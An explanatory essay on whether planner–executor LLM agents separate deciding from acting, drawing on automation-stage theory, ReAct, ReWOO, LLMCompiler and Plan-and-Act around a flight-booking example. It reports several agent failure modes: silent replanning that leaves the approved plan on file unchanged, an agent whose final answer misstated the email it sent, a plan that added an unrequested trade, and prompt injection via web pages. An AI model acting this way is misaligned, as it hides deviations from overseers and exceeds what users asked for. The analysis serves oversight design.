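# Whether planner–executor and role-specialised AI agents separate deciding from acting

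## The four stages of automation and what it would take to separate them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. Tools are ordinary programs that search the web, read files, send messages or make payments. The model writes a request for a tool, software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. In the simplest agents, one model does all the thinking and makes all the requests. In planner–executor agents, one component, the planner, writes the steps of a task, and another, the executor, carries them out, usually by calling tools. Role-specialised systems divide the work further, among agents that research, plan, execute and check.

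Developers adopt these designs mostly for cost, reliability and security, but the designs also resemble an older practice in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Engineers in that field have long divided automated work into stages so that they can choose the stage at which a person steps in. An agent with a separate planner seems to provide such a stage without extra design work, because somebody can read the plan before anything happens.

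### The four-stage model

The usual division of automation into four stages comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which aimed to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Information acquisition is sensing and collecting data, as when a radar detects two aircraft. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, as when software projects the two flight paths and finds that they cross. Decision selection is choosing what to do, such as which aircraft should climb. Action implementation is carrying out that choice, here by having the aircraft climb.

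A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues describe these degrees with a ten-point scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. Higher still, the computer acts and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts and ignores the person. A control room can automate acquisition and analysis almost fully while automating decision very little.

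This freedom matters because automation, in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Controllers have to keep track of the traffic to choose a manoeuvre. If they only watch a computer choose, they may lose track of it and then have little information to work from when the computer chooses badly. When the stages are separate, a designer can automate the tedious collection of information and leave the next step to the person responsible for it.

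That only works if the task has a stage boundary, a point where one stage ends before the next begins. In the control room the boundary is almost physical. The radar picture is on a screen, the controller speaks the instruction, and the aircraft does not climb while the controller is still thinking. Parasuraman and colleagues knew that the four stages simplify human thought, in which perceiving, deciding and acting overlap and run in cycles. This overlap does not undermine the model as a design tool, because a designer needs a point at which a person can stop the machine, however that person thinks.

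In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) apply the model to generative AI and conclude that it automates all four stages at once. They caution that older findings, such as the "lumberjack effect" (the more a system automates, the more performance drops when it fails), come from trained operators in bounded domains. Whether these findings apply to untrained users who ask for anything is an open question. A designer can therefore use the four stages to find where a person could step in, but not to predict how well an ordinary user will do there.

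### The interleaved loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the interleaved loop, the design that most agents still follow. One model writes a line of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it produces a final answer. At each time *t*, an ordinary agent picks an action from a set *A*, given a context *c<sub>t</sub>* that holds everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. Picking from *L* means writing a "thought", which has no effect on the outside world but joins the context, where it can influence whatever comes next. Reasoning and acting are therefore two kinds of output from one policy, and both go into the same context. On tasks with many actions, the model also determines when to write a thought.

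Stage boundaries in such a loop last about one turn. The model chooses a tool call, the call runs, and the result enters the context. The model can then revise any earlier choice, including the overall plan if it wrote one. Yao and colleagues consider this a strength, and give the example of a cook who finds there is no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead.

Yao and colleagues supported this with results from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where a 2022 Google model succeeded 71% of the time with interleaved thoughts and 45% of the time with actions alone. Results were more mixed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. In 200 runs labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model could only reason, and none when it could also look things up. But reasoning errors, which include runs where the model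 kept repeating itself, rose from 16% of failures to 47%. Still, a designer who separates the stages gives up the valuable ability to base choices on what the last search found.

The loop is still the prevailing design, according to Afoud and Wu (2026) in *VReAct*, who describe most deployed frameworks as this loop with a list of tools attached. They object that one model with one prompt chooses the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough, while no component outside the loop can reject its output.

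A person can intervene, up to a point. In a blog post on *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) describe a household-game run that failed because the model's thought at the seventeenth step contained a false statement. After a human inspector edited that thought and one other, the agent completed the task. This form of control is rather impressive and takes little effort, but it depends on the inspector knowing which sentence to change, since nothing in the loop marks one thought as the decision and the rest as commentary.

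### Booking a flight in a loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest refundable flight from Vienna to Lisbon for under 400 euros. The assistant is an interleaved loop. Its search returns three fares: 290 euros non-refundable, 360 refundable and 385 refundable. It writes that the 360-euro fare is the cheapest that qualifies, then opens the fare conditions and finds that the airline refunds this ticket only as a voucher. It writes that a voucher is not really a refund and starts the checkout for the 385-euro fare, but the price has risen to 410. The assistant then writes that 410 is over the limit and that the 360-euro fare is, after all, listed as refundable. It books that fare, and the user receives a confirmation.

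No single step here is absurd, but between tool calls the assistant decided twice, in opposite ways, whether a voucher counts as a refund. That was the question the user would most have wanted to hear about. The best point for a designer to involve the user was just before the final booking, when there was one definite ticket to consider. Before the search there were no fares to choose from, and the choice made after it changed twice. But the loop treats a booking like a search because both are tool calls.

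*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) borrows the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for an action that improves the basis for a later choice without necessarily completing the task. It describes three modes, and booking the flight can involve all of them. Searching for fares acquires missing evidence. Putting the fares in a table by refund terms transforms evidence the agent already has. Starting a checkout to see the final price probes a system for information. In the four-stage model, these calls belong to acquisition and analysis, even though the agent's log lists them alongside the booking, which is action implementation.

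Probing is hard to classify because a checkout that holds a seat for ten minutes gathers information and also changes something in the airline's system. In other cases, the distinction between gathering information and acting means that "before any tool runs" is earlier than "before the agent acts". A plan made before any tool runs is therefore made before the agent has gathered evidence, as well as before it books.

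### The claim and three tests for it

The claim under test is that giving planning and execution to different components restores the boundaries between stages. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) argue for this claim at length in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a guide for developers. In the pattern they recommend, a planner writes a complete multi-step plan and a separate executor carries it out one step at a time. The planner settles the sequence of actions before the agent uses any outside tool or data, which in their view makes the agent predictable and leaves an auditable record of its planned actions. A verifier, who may be a human expert, can inspect the plan before the executor starts.

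Del Rosario and colleagues also argue that a fixed plan is more secure. An interleaved loop reads a web page before generating its next move, so hostile instructions on the page can make it take an action nobody asked for. Under a fixed plan, those instructions arrive too late to add a step. They acknowledge, however, that the instructions can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next.

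In the four-stage model, the planner decides, the executor acts, and the finished plan is the boundary between them. But the guide says the executor can be a few lines of code that call functions in sequence, a small language model that matches each step to a tool, or a full ReAct agent working on one step of the plan. The ReAct case gives reason to doubt the separation, because the planner still sets each step but the executor both decides and acts within it.

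The claim has three conditions that can fail separately. Dividing it this way is not standard in the field, but it distinguishes questions that a phrase like "separation of planning and execution" combines.

- Order: the decision is complete before action starts.
- Fidelity: the action carries out that decision and no other.
- Stopping point: a person can inspect the decision at the boundary and change it.

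Applying the order test requires care about what counts as the decision. A plan for the flight might have four steps: search for fares, drop those that are not refundable, pick the cheapest under 400 euros, and book it. The planner fixes this procedure before anything runs, but the choice of ticket and the meaning of "refundable" are decided during the run. Fixing the procedure in advance is enough for some tasks, where people care only about the procedure, but it probably isn't enough for the flight.

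Fidelity can fail no matter how good the plan is. For example, if a user has approved the 385-euro ticket but the executor books the 360-euro one with the voucher, the decision was complete and the executor didn't follow it.

The stopping-point test requires a human checkpoint, where the system waits for a person to approve, edit or reject what comes next. A system can satisfy order and fidelity and still run from plan to booking without a pause. It can also pause in the wrong place. A user who approves the four-step plan above agrees to a sensible way to shop for flights but gets no say about vouchers.

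Separate components do not guarantee any of this, and other designs can achieve it too. In the Lisbon case, a single interleaved loop would have put the right question to the user without a planner, if software had blocked every booking call until the user confirmed the exact ticket. Any argument for planner–executor designs therefore has to be based on how they behave when they run.

### Advisory and enforced plans, declared and silent re-planning

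Much of that behaviour depends on whether the plan is advisory or enforced. An advisory plan is text in the executor's prompt that the executor need not follow. Ordinary software runs an enforced plan step by step, so the model cannot skip or reorder the steps.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built both kinds around the same language models. In one condition, the model writes a plan and hands it to a generic ReAct executor, whose control loop is the same as it would be without a plan. The plan serves only as context, and the executors often failed to preserve its structure. In the other condition, the model names the kind of planning it wants and a fixed program sends the task to an executor built for that kind, so the model's choice determines what runs and when.

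Del Rosario and colleagues write that the plan is more than a suggestion and "will govern the agent's behavior". This describes an enforced plan, which can look identical on screen to an advisory one. The flight executor could read all four steps of an advisory plan and then go straight to booking the first fare it found. To enforce the plan, a program would run the search, filter, choice and booking in order, roughly as in ReWOO and LLMCompiler, two 2023 designs that write the plan before any tool runs. Even then, the program enforces only the sequence. If a language model carries out the filter step, it settles the voucher question within that step, and the program moves on to the next one.

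Something unexpected can also happen while a plan is being carried out, such as a fare rising to 410 euros during checkout. Oota and colleagues built a "predefined" executor, which follows its original plan whatever happens, and a "sequential" one, which observes the outcome of each step and revises the remaining steps when necessary. A revision counts as declared replanning when the planner makes it and the system records the result as a new plan. In silent replanning, the executor changes course without producing a new plan or notifying anyone.

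In the flight example, declared replanning would send the 410-euro price back to the planner, which would write new steps, perhaps a search of the following day's flights, and the log would show both plans. In silent replanning, the executor books the voucher fare and the old plan stays on file unchanged. The order test gives the same result in both cases, since a complete plan came first. Fidelity fails in the silent case, but the record doesn't show it. In the declared case, the action matches the latest plan, which may not be the one the user approved. Unless the system stops again for approval, the user who agreed to the 385-euro ticket learns of the change from the log or the airline.

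## Plans written before any tool runs: ReWOO and LLMCompiler

ReWOO and LLMCompiler both hold execution to a plan that a language model writes without seeing any tool's output. They are therefore the agent designs most likely to finish deciding before they act.

ReWOO and LLMCompiler were designed to cut costs and waiting time, and their papers make no claims about oversight. Del Rosario and colleagues, among others, made such claims later.

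### How ReWOO works

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", divides an agent into a Planner, a set of Workers and a Solver.

The Planner is a language model that receives the task, a description of each tool and at least one worked example, then writes the whole plan in one go. Each step has a tool call and a sentence explaining the step's purpose. Every call has a label (#E1, #E2 and so on, with E for evidence), which later steps can use in place of the call's result, since that result does not exist yet.

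The Planner's prompt includes an example about three people who worked a total of 157 hours. Thomas worked *x* hours, Toby ten fewer than twice that, and Rebecca eight fewer than Toby. The first step sends the equation to WolframAlpha, an online mathematics service, and labels the reply #E1. The second uses a language model to get the value of *x* from #E1 and labels it #E2. The last sends the expression (2 × #E2 − 10) − 8 to a calculator. The Planner can write all three steps before *x* is found to be 37, because #E2 stands in for the number.

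The Workers are the tools. Software calls them in turn and replaces each label with the stored result. It does not call the Planner again. The Solver, another call to a language model, then reads the task, the plan and all the evidence, and writes the answer. Xu and colleagues found that telling the Solver to use the evidence "with caution" improved the answers, probably because the Solver could then make up for some earlier mistakes.

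One of the Workers is a language model. In the example about working hours, it only reads off a number, but the Planner can give it any instruction, including one to choose something.

### What ReWOO saved in 2023

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The commercial models that Xu and colleagues used kept no memory between calls, so an interleaved loop had to send its entire history again at every step. Let Θ count tokens, and let *Q* be the question, *C* the standing instructions, *S* the worked examples and *k* the number of steps. At step *j* the loop adds a thought *T<sub>j</sub>*, an action *A<sub>j</sub>* and an observation *O<sub>j</sub>*. Its total input is

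*N*<sub>loop</sub> = *k*·Θ(*Q* + *C* + *S*) + Σ<sub>*j*=1…*k*−1</sub> (*k* − *j*)·Θ(*T<sub>j</sub>* + *A<sub>j</sub>* + *O<sub>j</sub>*)

The factor (*k* − *j*) is the number of later calls that have to read step *j* again, and it makes the total grow with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO calls the Planner once and the Solver once. With *P<sub>j</sub>* for the plan text of a step and *E<sub>j</sub>* for its evidence, the input is roughly

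*N*<sub>ReWOO</sub> ≈ 2Θ(*Q* + *C*) + Θ(*S*) + Σ<sub>*j*=1…*k*</sub> Θ(*P<sub>j</sub>* + *E<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose the question takes 50 tokens, the instructions 250 and the examples 1,200, and each step adds 300. A five-step task then uses 10,500 input tokens with the loop and 3,300 with ReWOO. A ten-step task uses 28,500 and 4,800. The formula leaves out the tokens that language-model Workers use, although Xu and colleagues counted those in their experiments.

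Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO with GPT-3.5 on six public benchmarks of question answering and reasoning. Overall, it used 64% fewer tokens than a ReAct loop. On HotpotQA, the cost of a thousand questions fell from $19.59 to $3.97, but on StrategyQA, where the loop needed fewer than three steps on average, ReWOO saved only 24% of tokens. It was also slightly more accurate on every benchmark. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the accuracies in their results table give an average of 2.6. On three of the six benchmarks, GPT-3.5 without tools did better than either agent, so these results are stronger evidence about token use than about the quality of plans.

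To find out why planning before seeing any tool results did not hurt accuracy, Xu and colleagues labelled 100 failures of each agent on HotpotQA. They found faulty reasoning in 76 of the loop's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. The loop often tried one tool, got nothing, tried another, and went back to the first until it reached its token limit. ReWOO never reached the limit, but some of its plans relied on wrong assumptions about what a tool would return. One plan was to look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age, though the page might not give it.

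Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." The loop's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They correctly describe ReWOO as relatively robust, but the result is not very reassuring. Without evidence, the Solver presumably relied on what the model had learned in training, and the same model scored 37.8% when asked directly. Continuing after an empty search is also harmless only if the last step is an answer rather than an action such as a payment.

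Xu and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this design. One task in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, is to put a vase in a safe, in a room full of shelves, drawers and cabinets. A Planner that cannot observe the room has to write a plan covering every place the vase might be.

### LLMCompiler's graph of tasks

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on speed. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, can identify which instructions may run at the same time. LLMCompiler does the same for tool calls.

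Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. The planner, again a language model, writes three tasks: $1 searches for Microsoft's value, $2 searches for Apple's, and $3 does the arithmetic with $1 and $2 as placeholders. The tasks form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each task to any task that needs its result. The Task Fetching Unit, a simple queue that needs no language model, releases every task whose inputs are ready and replaces the placeholders with the real figures. The Executor runs the released tasks in parallel. In this example, the two searches run at the same time, and the arithmetic starts once both have finished. A language model then reads the results and writes the answer.

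In tests from late 2023 with GPT models, LLMCompiler answered HotpotQA's comparison questions 1.8 times as fast as ReAct, at less than a third of the cost. On a film-recommendation task that requires eight searches, it was 3.7 times as fast and cost about a seventh as much.

A plan that makes the agent finish gathering information before it chooses also restores one stage boundary, between acquisition and decision. In the film task, ReAct stopped early in about 85% of cases, making its recommendation before it had looked up all eight films. LLMCompiler completed all eight searches in 99% of cases, and its accuracy was 77%, against 69% for ReAct and 72% for a ReAct agent with extra instructions not to stop early. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler likewise opened every item in a list of about ten before choosing one. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 56% of shopping instructions and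 ReAct on 35%, although LLMCompiler took 27 seconds per instruction and ReAct 20. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, cites this slower run as a sign that the design's benefits depend on the workload.

Writing a long plan takes time, so LLMCompiler has a streaming mode that starts each task as soon as the planner has written it and its inputs are ready, even if the rest of the plan is unfinished. On ParallelQA, a set of 113 mathematical questions about facts, streaming cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds, but on HotpotQA and the film task it saved only 1% to 3%. The headline speeds in Kim and colleagues match the runs with streaming on. In that mode, some tasks may run before the plan is complete. This is harmless for a search, but a payment that depended on no other task could go out before the planner had finished. Anyone who wants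 to read the whole plan before any task runs has to turn streaming off, which would have added very little time on two of these three benchmarks.

LLMCompiler can also send results back to the planner. Kim and colleagues tested this option on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Promising partial results can't be identified in advance, so the planner plans a single round in which tools propose moves, rate them and keep the best. If none reaches 24, the best partial results go back to the planner, which writes a new graph. With GPT-4, this solved 75% of 100 puzzles, about the same as an earlier step-by-step search method, in roughly a third of the time. This kind of replanning could also help with the Lisbon flight, because a planner that received the fares could write a booking step for a particular ticket. Some agents go further and return to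 the planner after every step.

LLMCompiler's failures seldom came from the plan. Kim and colleagues traced 36 failures on ParallelQA and attributed 8% to the planner, 64% to the execution of individual tasks and 28% to the final answer. The mathematics tool, which used a language model to interpret its input, often picked the wrong quantity or converted units incorrectly. A review of the plans before execution would have found nothing wrong in about nine in ten of these cases.

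### What separation gains with newer models

GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so the savings reported in 2023 might not hold for stronger models. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*. They kept the tools and examples the same and varied only whether the model wrote a complete plan or one call at a time. The plan-first agents could replan when a call failed, which many earlier studies had not allowed.

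On questions about knowledge bases and Wikipedia, accuracy was about equal, and the plan-first agents usually used a third to a half as many input tokens. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% on one benchmark when it planned first and 69% when it worked step by step, partly because it kept repeating identical calls after a failure in step-by-step work, while Qwen3, an open-weight model, did worse with a full plan on sets of combined HotpotQA questions, at 52% against 62%. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions and think step-by-step work may still suit exploratory tasks.

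*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much exploration can matter by comparing ReWOO and ReAct, both running on GPT-4.1, in a simulated collection of online services. When both agents were limited to tools retrieved in advance, ReWOO completed 37% of ToolBench tasks and ReAct 34%. On API-Bank, a smaller benchmark of 50 tasks, ReWOO completed 12% and ReAct 20%. But when ReAct could look for more tools during the run, its ToolBench score rose to 53%. Most of ReWOO's shortfall on ToolBench therefore came from fixing the tools early, which lowered ReAct's score too. ReWOO cannot easily avoid this, because its Planner has to name a tool for each step before any step has run.

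These studies compare plans written in advance with plans made along the way. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines the division of an agent into components. Sompalle ran GPT-4o on tasks from MCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, in three arrangements: a single agent that planned, executed and kept the memory; a planner and an executor that shared a memory; and a fully separate planner, executor and memory. Sompalle tested each arrangement with 6 to 25 distractors, which added irrelevant material to the task. The quality scores below are out of ten.

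| Measure | Single agent | Fully separated |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Tool appropriateness | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Dependency awareness | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Planning effectiveness | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Time with 6 distractors | 71 s | 189 s |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 s | 260 s |

All three arrangements completed every task, but the single agent led on all five quality scores. Sompalle suggests that it benefits from seeing its own record of calls and results, which serves as a kind of extra reasoning. The separated agents scaled better. When the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, their running time grew by a factor of 1.38, compared with 3.24 for the single agent, though the single agent was still faster at 25. The partly split arrangement had neither advantage, since it led on no quality score and its running time rose from 108 to 244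 seconds.

With 15 tasks per configuration and only one model, now an old one, the narrower gaps in the table mean little. The choice of model probably matters more than the arrangement. *MCP-Bench* (2025), which uses the same score names, found that models differed most sharply in planning effectiveness, and the two arrangements here are only 0.14 points apart on the score of that name. Even so, Sompalle has reason to write in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* that the results challenge the assumption that modular agents are always better. Writing the plan first often saves tokens, but dividing the work among components did not improve planning quality in this test. A developer who wants separation for oversight will have to justify it on those grounds.

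### The flight to Lisbon as a ReWOO plan

The flight booking from the previous section is easy to write in ReWOO's format. The search and booking tools are invented for this example, but the language-model Worker between them is a standard part of ReWOO.

```
Plan: Find fares from Vienna to Lisbon.
#E1 = SearchFares[Vienna to Lisbon]

Plan: Choose the cheapest refundable fare under 400 euros.
#E2 = LLM[Which refundable fare under 400 euros is cheapest? Given: #E1]

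Plan: Book the chosen fare.
#E3 = BookFlight[#E2]
```

The Planner fixes these steps before the search begins, when #E2 is still an empty label. During execution, a model reads the three fares and picks the one for 360 euros because the airline lists it as refundable. The next step books it immediately. Whoever approved the plan did so without knowing which flight it would book.

The voucher doesn't come up in this plan because no step opens the fare conditions, where the interleaved loop found it. A more careful Planner could add a step that fetches the conditions of every fare in #E1, but the model at the following step would still settle the voucher question on its own. If the price rose to 410 euros at checkout, the outcome would depend on how somebody had programmed the booking tool, which might return an error or pay the higher price.

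The Solver runs too late to influence the actions in the plan. On a HotpotQA question, it still makes the agent's decision, because the earlier steps only collect material that the Solver uses to choose an answer. When the plan ends in a booking, however, the Solver reads the evidence after the purchase and can only report it.

### A boundary in an unusual place

ReWOO departs from the human-factors sequence by deciding on the steps first. It then acquires information, analyses it, chooses a flight and books it. ReWOO does separate planner from executor, but the boundary falls before it acquires information. An air traffic controller relies on a boundary between choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. In the flight-booking plan, that boundary would fall between #E2 and #E3, where the program continues without stopping.

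ReWOO therefore passes the order test for the procedure but not for the flight. LLMCompiler does the same with streaming off, but with streaming on it can fail for the procedure too.

Even a better planner cannot write down values that no tool has returned yet. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) plans without these values, using a conventional search algorithm. The algorithm records, for example, that a latitude will be available, but not which city's. For a request about the weather in Paris and Nice, it plans one lookup of coordinates, and a language model adds the lookup for Nice during the run. A verifier checks whether each call concerned the right city or day, but only after the call. Shrestha and colleagues point out that for tools with side effects, this is too late to undo an action aimed at the wrong target.

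How much this matters depends on which values are missing. In one sample run published by Xu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to email Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, about a teaching-assistant job. The Planner wrote the full text of the email in advance, so a reviewer could have read it and noticed that the signature was still a blank "[Name]". But the plan gave the address only as #E3, which stood for the result of a web search. The search returned three fragments such as "@fb.com", with nothing before the @ sign, and the email tool still reported "email sent". The Solver then showed the user a differently worded email, so the final answer was not a reliable record of what the agent had done.

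In another of their sample runs, a user asked whether any stock was worth buying that day. The plan was to look up market recommendations and then call a tool that places trades, although the user had asked only for advice. The trading tool returned nothing, but a reviewer could have seen the trade in the plan beforehand, even though the stock's name was still a placeholder. Reading a plan in advance is a good way to find an unwanted kind of action, but it is much less useful for judging whether the agent will choose the right ticket, stock or address.

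A planner can narrow the gap by writing more of the decision into the plan. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a "decision-complete" plan, which leaves the executor no judgement calls. Each step must name the exact tool and arguments and cover both success and failure. Such a plan for a flight task might state that a voucher does not count as a refund, and a reviewer could accept or object to that rule before the search. But the planner would have to think of vouchers before any search had turned one up. The same prompt forbids steps that wait for user input, and its developers adopted the wording partly to stop the executor from asking the user for clarification. An executor that found an unforeseen voucher would have no instruction for it and would be discouraged from asking the user.

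## Plans left open or revised during the run

If a planner that works before any tool runs is missing facts, it can write steps for every case, as a "decision-complete" plan tries to do, word a step loosely and leave the rest to the executor, or write a new plan once the facts come in. These options change when the system decides and sometimes which component decides, so they also change how much a person learns from reading the plan.

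### How many cases a complete plan has to cover

A plan may depend on yes-or-no facts that the agent will learn only during the task, such as whether an airline refunds a ticket in cash. Each of these facts can double the number of paths the plan has to cover, so a plan that allows for *k* facts can have up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> paths. For the Lisbon flight, the refund terms, the price at checkout and the availability of a seat give up to 8 paths. Ten facts can give 1,024, and twenty can give more than a million.

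Automated planning, a field of computer science much older than language models, includes contingent planning, in which the planner writes a tree in advance, with a branch for each result that a sensing action might return. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) point out that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the problem, which makes a complete tree infeasible even for moderately complex problems.

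The maximum number of paths is 2<sup>*k*</sup>, but many tasks need far fewer. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) distinguishes a balanced tree, with up to *k* branch points on every path, from a "linear" plan, which has one main line of actions and simple side branches. A linear plan with *k* yes-or-no branch points has only *k* + 1 paths. A plan for booking a flight could be nearly linear, with the agent checking the cheapest fare and moving to the next if the airline refunds it only as a voucher. A rule such as "skip any fare refunded only as a voucher" is even shorter and works for any number of fares.

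All these counts assume the planner knows which facts might matter. The formal definition of contingent planning includes the possible facts and the actions that reveal them in the problem statement. The flight planner was given no such list, and the agent came across the voucher only because it happened to open the fare conditions.

The classical alternative is replanning. The planner assumes values for the unknown facts and writes one ordinary plan, which the agent follows until an observation contradicts an assumption. The planner then writes a new plan. Brafman and Shani illustrate their method with a grid that hides two monsters, each in one of two squares, so there are four possible worlds. The planner guesses one world and plans as if every observation will fit it. If the agent smells a monster where the guess put none, the planner discards that world and picks another.

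This avoids the large tree, but the agent must be able to recover from a wrong guess. In the basic version of the grid, the agent cannot enter a monster's square, so a wrong guess only leads to a detour. Brafman and Shani also tested problems with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Their proof that the method succeeds depends on assumptions about how the states connect. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives the physical example of a rover on the Moon that cannot restore a hardware connector it has damaged. Buying a ticket that the airline won't refund in cash is also a dead end, so an agent can safely assume that a fare is refundable while it searches but needs to check before it pays.

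### Suchman and Yan on what plans leave out

The best-known argument that plans cannot settle every choice comes from the anthropologist Suchman (1985), whose Xerox research report *Plans and Situated Actions* became an influential book in 1987. She studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which was designed on the assumption that people act by carrying out plans. Suchman held that plans are "necessarily vague" because people write them to cover circumstances they cannot foresee.

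Suchman argues that more careful writing would not remove the vagueness. She draws on an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down what the participants in a short conversation had really been talking about. The task grew as Garfinkel demanded more precision, because every clarification added words that also needed clarifying, and the students eventually gave up. Instructions have the same problem, so following one always includes working out what it means in each case. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be looking at the terrain too.

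Changing "refundable" to "refundable in cash" in the flight plan would settle whether a voucher counts, but it would raise other questions, such as whether a cash refund minus a 150-euro fee counts.

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reached a similar view from building software. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, gives the example of two agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and the other builds a bird that looks like it belongs to a different game. Both follow their instructions, but the instructions do not mention visual style, so each agent chooses its own. Yan argues that actions carry "implicit decisions", which will conflict unless every agent learns of them.

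Yan also describes a small planner–executor system that some code editors used, in which a strong model described a change in words and a simpler model edited the file. When the edit went wrong, Yan says, the strong model had often left out an important detail. Yan prefers to have agents work one after another, each with the full record of what came before, or to use a single agent. This view rests on a practitioner's experience, without measurements, and Cognition sells a product, Devin, built that way. Yan still sees a use for planning. Devin reads the code and writes a plan before it starts, partly because a fixed structure means the system has to summarise its own work less often, and details get lost in those summaries.

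Suchman and Yan give good reasons to doubt that an executor ever acts without deciding anything, but their arguments do not show that the choices left to it are important. For example, any agent that books a flight also chooses which field of the form to fill in first, and no user needs to approve that choice.

### What a vague step can still settle

Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, accepts that no plan describes an action completely but objects to comparing plans with maps. Suchman's evidence about office procedures came from an accounting office where staff were reconstructing a payment after a purchase order had gone missing. Schmidt argues that studying a breakdown reveals little about how people use procedures on ordinary days, when they often follow them without deliberating.

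One of Schmidt's examples is a factory that used kanban cards to coordinate production. Each card named a part and a quantity, and workers were not allowed to make a part without a card for it. The card gave few instructions for making the part, but it controlled what workers made, how many and when, which was most of what managers needed to control. Schmidt calls such a plan a script, meaning that it permits a limited set of moves and leaves the details to the person making them.

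An agent's plan can limit a step without settling every detail. The booking step might read "book one of the fares found in step 1, for at most 400 euros in total, using only the booking tool". The executor still chooses the fare, but paying 410 euros or emailing the airline would break the step's conditions. In *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning with safety checks, the plan's steps come with conditions like these, and a monitor checks each proposed tool call and its arguments before the call runs. A person who approves the plan then knows the limits on what the executor may do, even without knowing which call it will make.

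Limits work best for things software can measure, such as prices, recipients, file paths and tool names. They are enough for a user who mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome, such as a large bill. In the Lisbon case, a price limit and the airline's "refundable" label leave two tickets, at 360 and 385 euros, and the difference between them is the voucher. The limits would have protected the user's budget but left the executor to make the one interesting choice, which of these two tickets to buy.

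### Plan-and-Act

Revising the plan during the run lets the planner address such questions when they arise. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent whose planner writes a new plan after each action the executor takes, whereas LLMCompiler returned to its planner after a whole round of tasks.

In one example, an agent is told to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first plan has two steps, which are to go to the "Contributors" section and then to identify and follow the top contributor. The planner cannot name the person yet because it has not seen the page. After the executor turns the first step into a click, the planner receives the new page along with the earlier plans and actions, and adds the contributor's name to the remaining plan. With a static plan, the executor would have had to work out who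 the top contributor was.

Language models' training data contained few examples of such plans, so Erdogan and colleagues generated some. One model created tasks similar to those in the benchmark, another attempted them on the websites, and a third selected the successful runs. A "teacher" model then read each successful run and wrote a plan that would have led to it, noting which actions belonged to which step. Plans that a teacher wrote without a run to read often did not match how the websites worked. To train the planner to revise, the researchers also gave the teacher the original plan and the actions up to the point where it needed changing. GPT-4o then wrote 10,000 further pairs of tasks and plans modelled on these, and another 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task where the agent had failed. The planner thus learned from plans written after the actions they described, and Suchman had observed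 that people often construct plans this way to make sense of what they did.

The tests used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The planner and executor were both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on benchmark data | Executor also trained on synthetic runs |
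|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained, static plan | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained, static plan | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Trained, new plan after every step | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |

Revising the plan raised the best score from 43.63% to 53.94%, or about 17 more tasks out of 165. All three executors improved, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on revised plans, since the static planner did not receive it. Having the models reason in writing before each plan and action raised the score further, to 57.58%.

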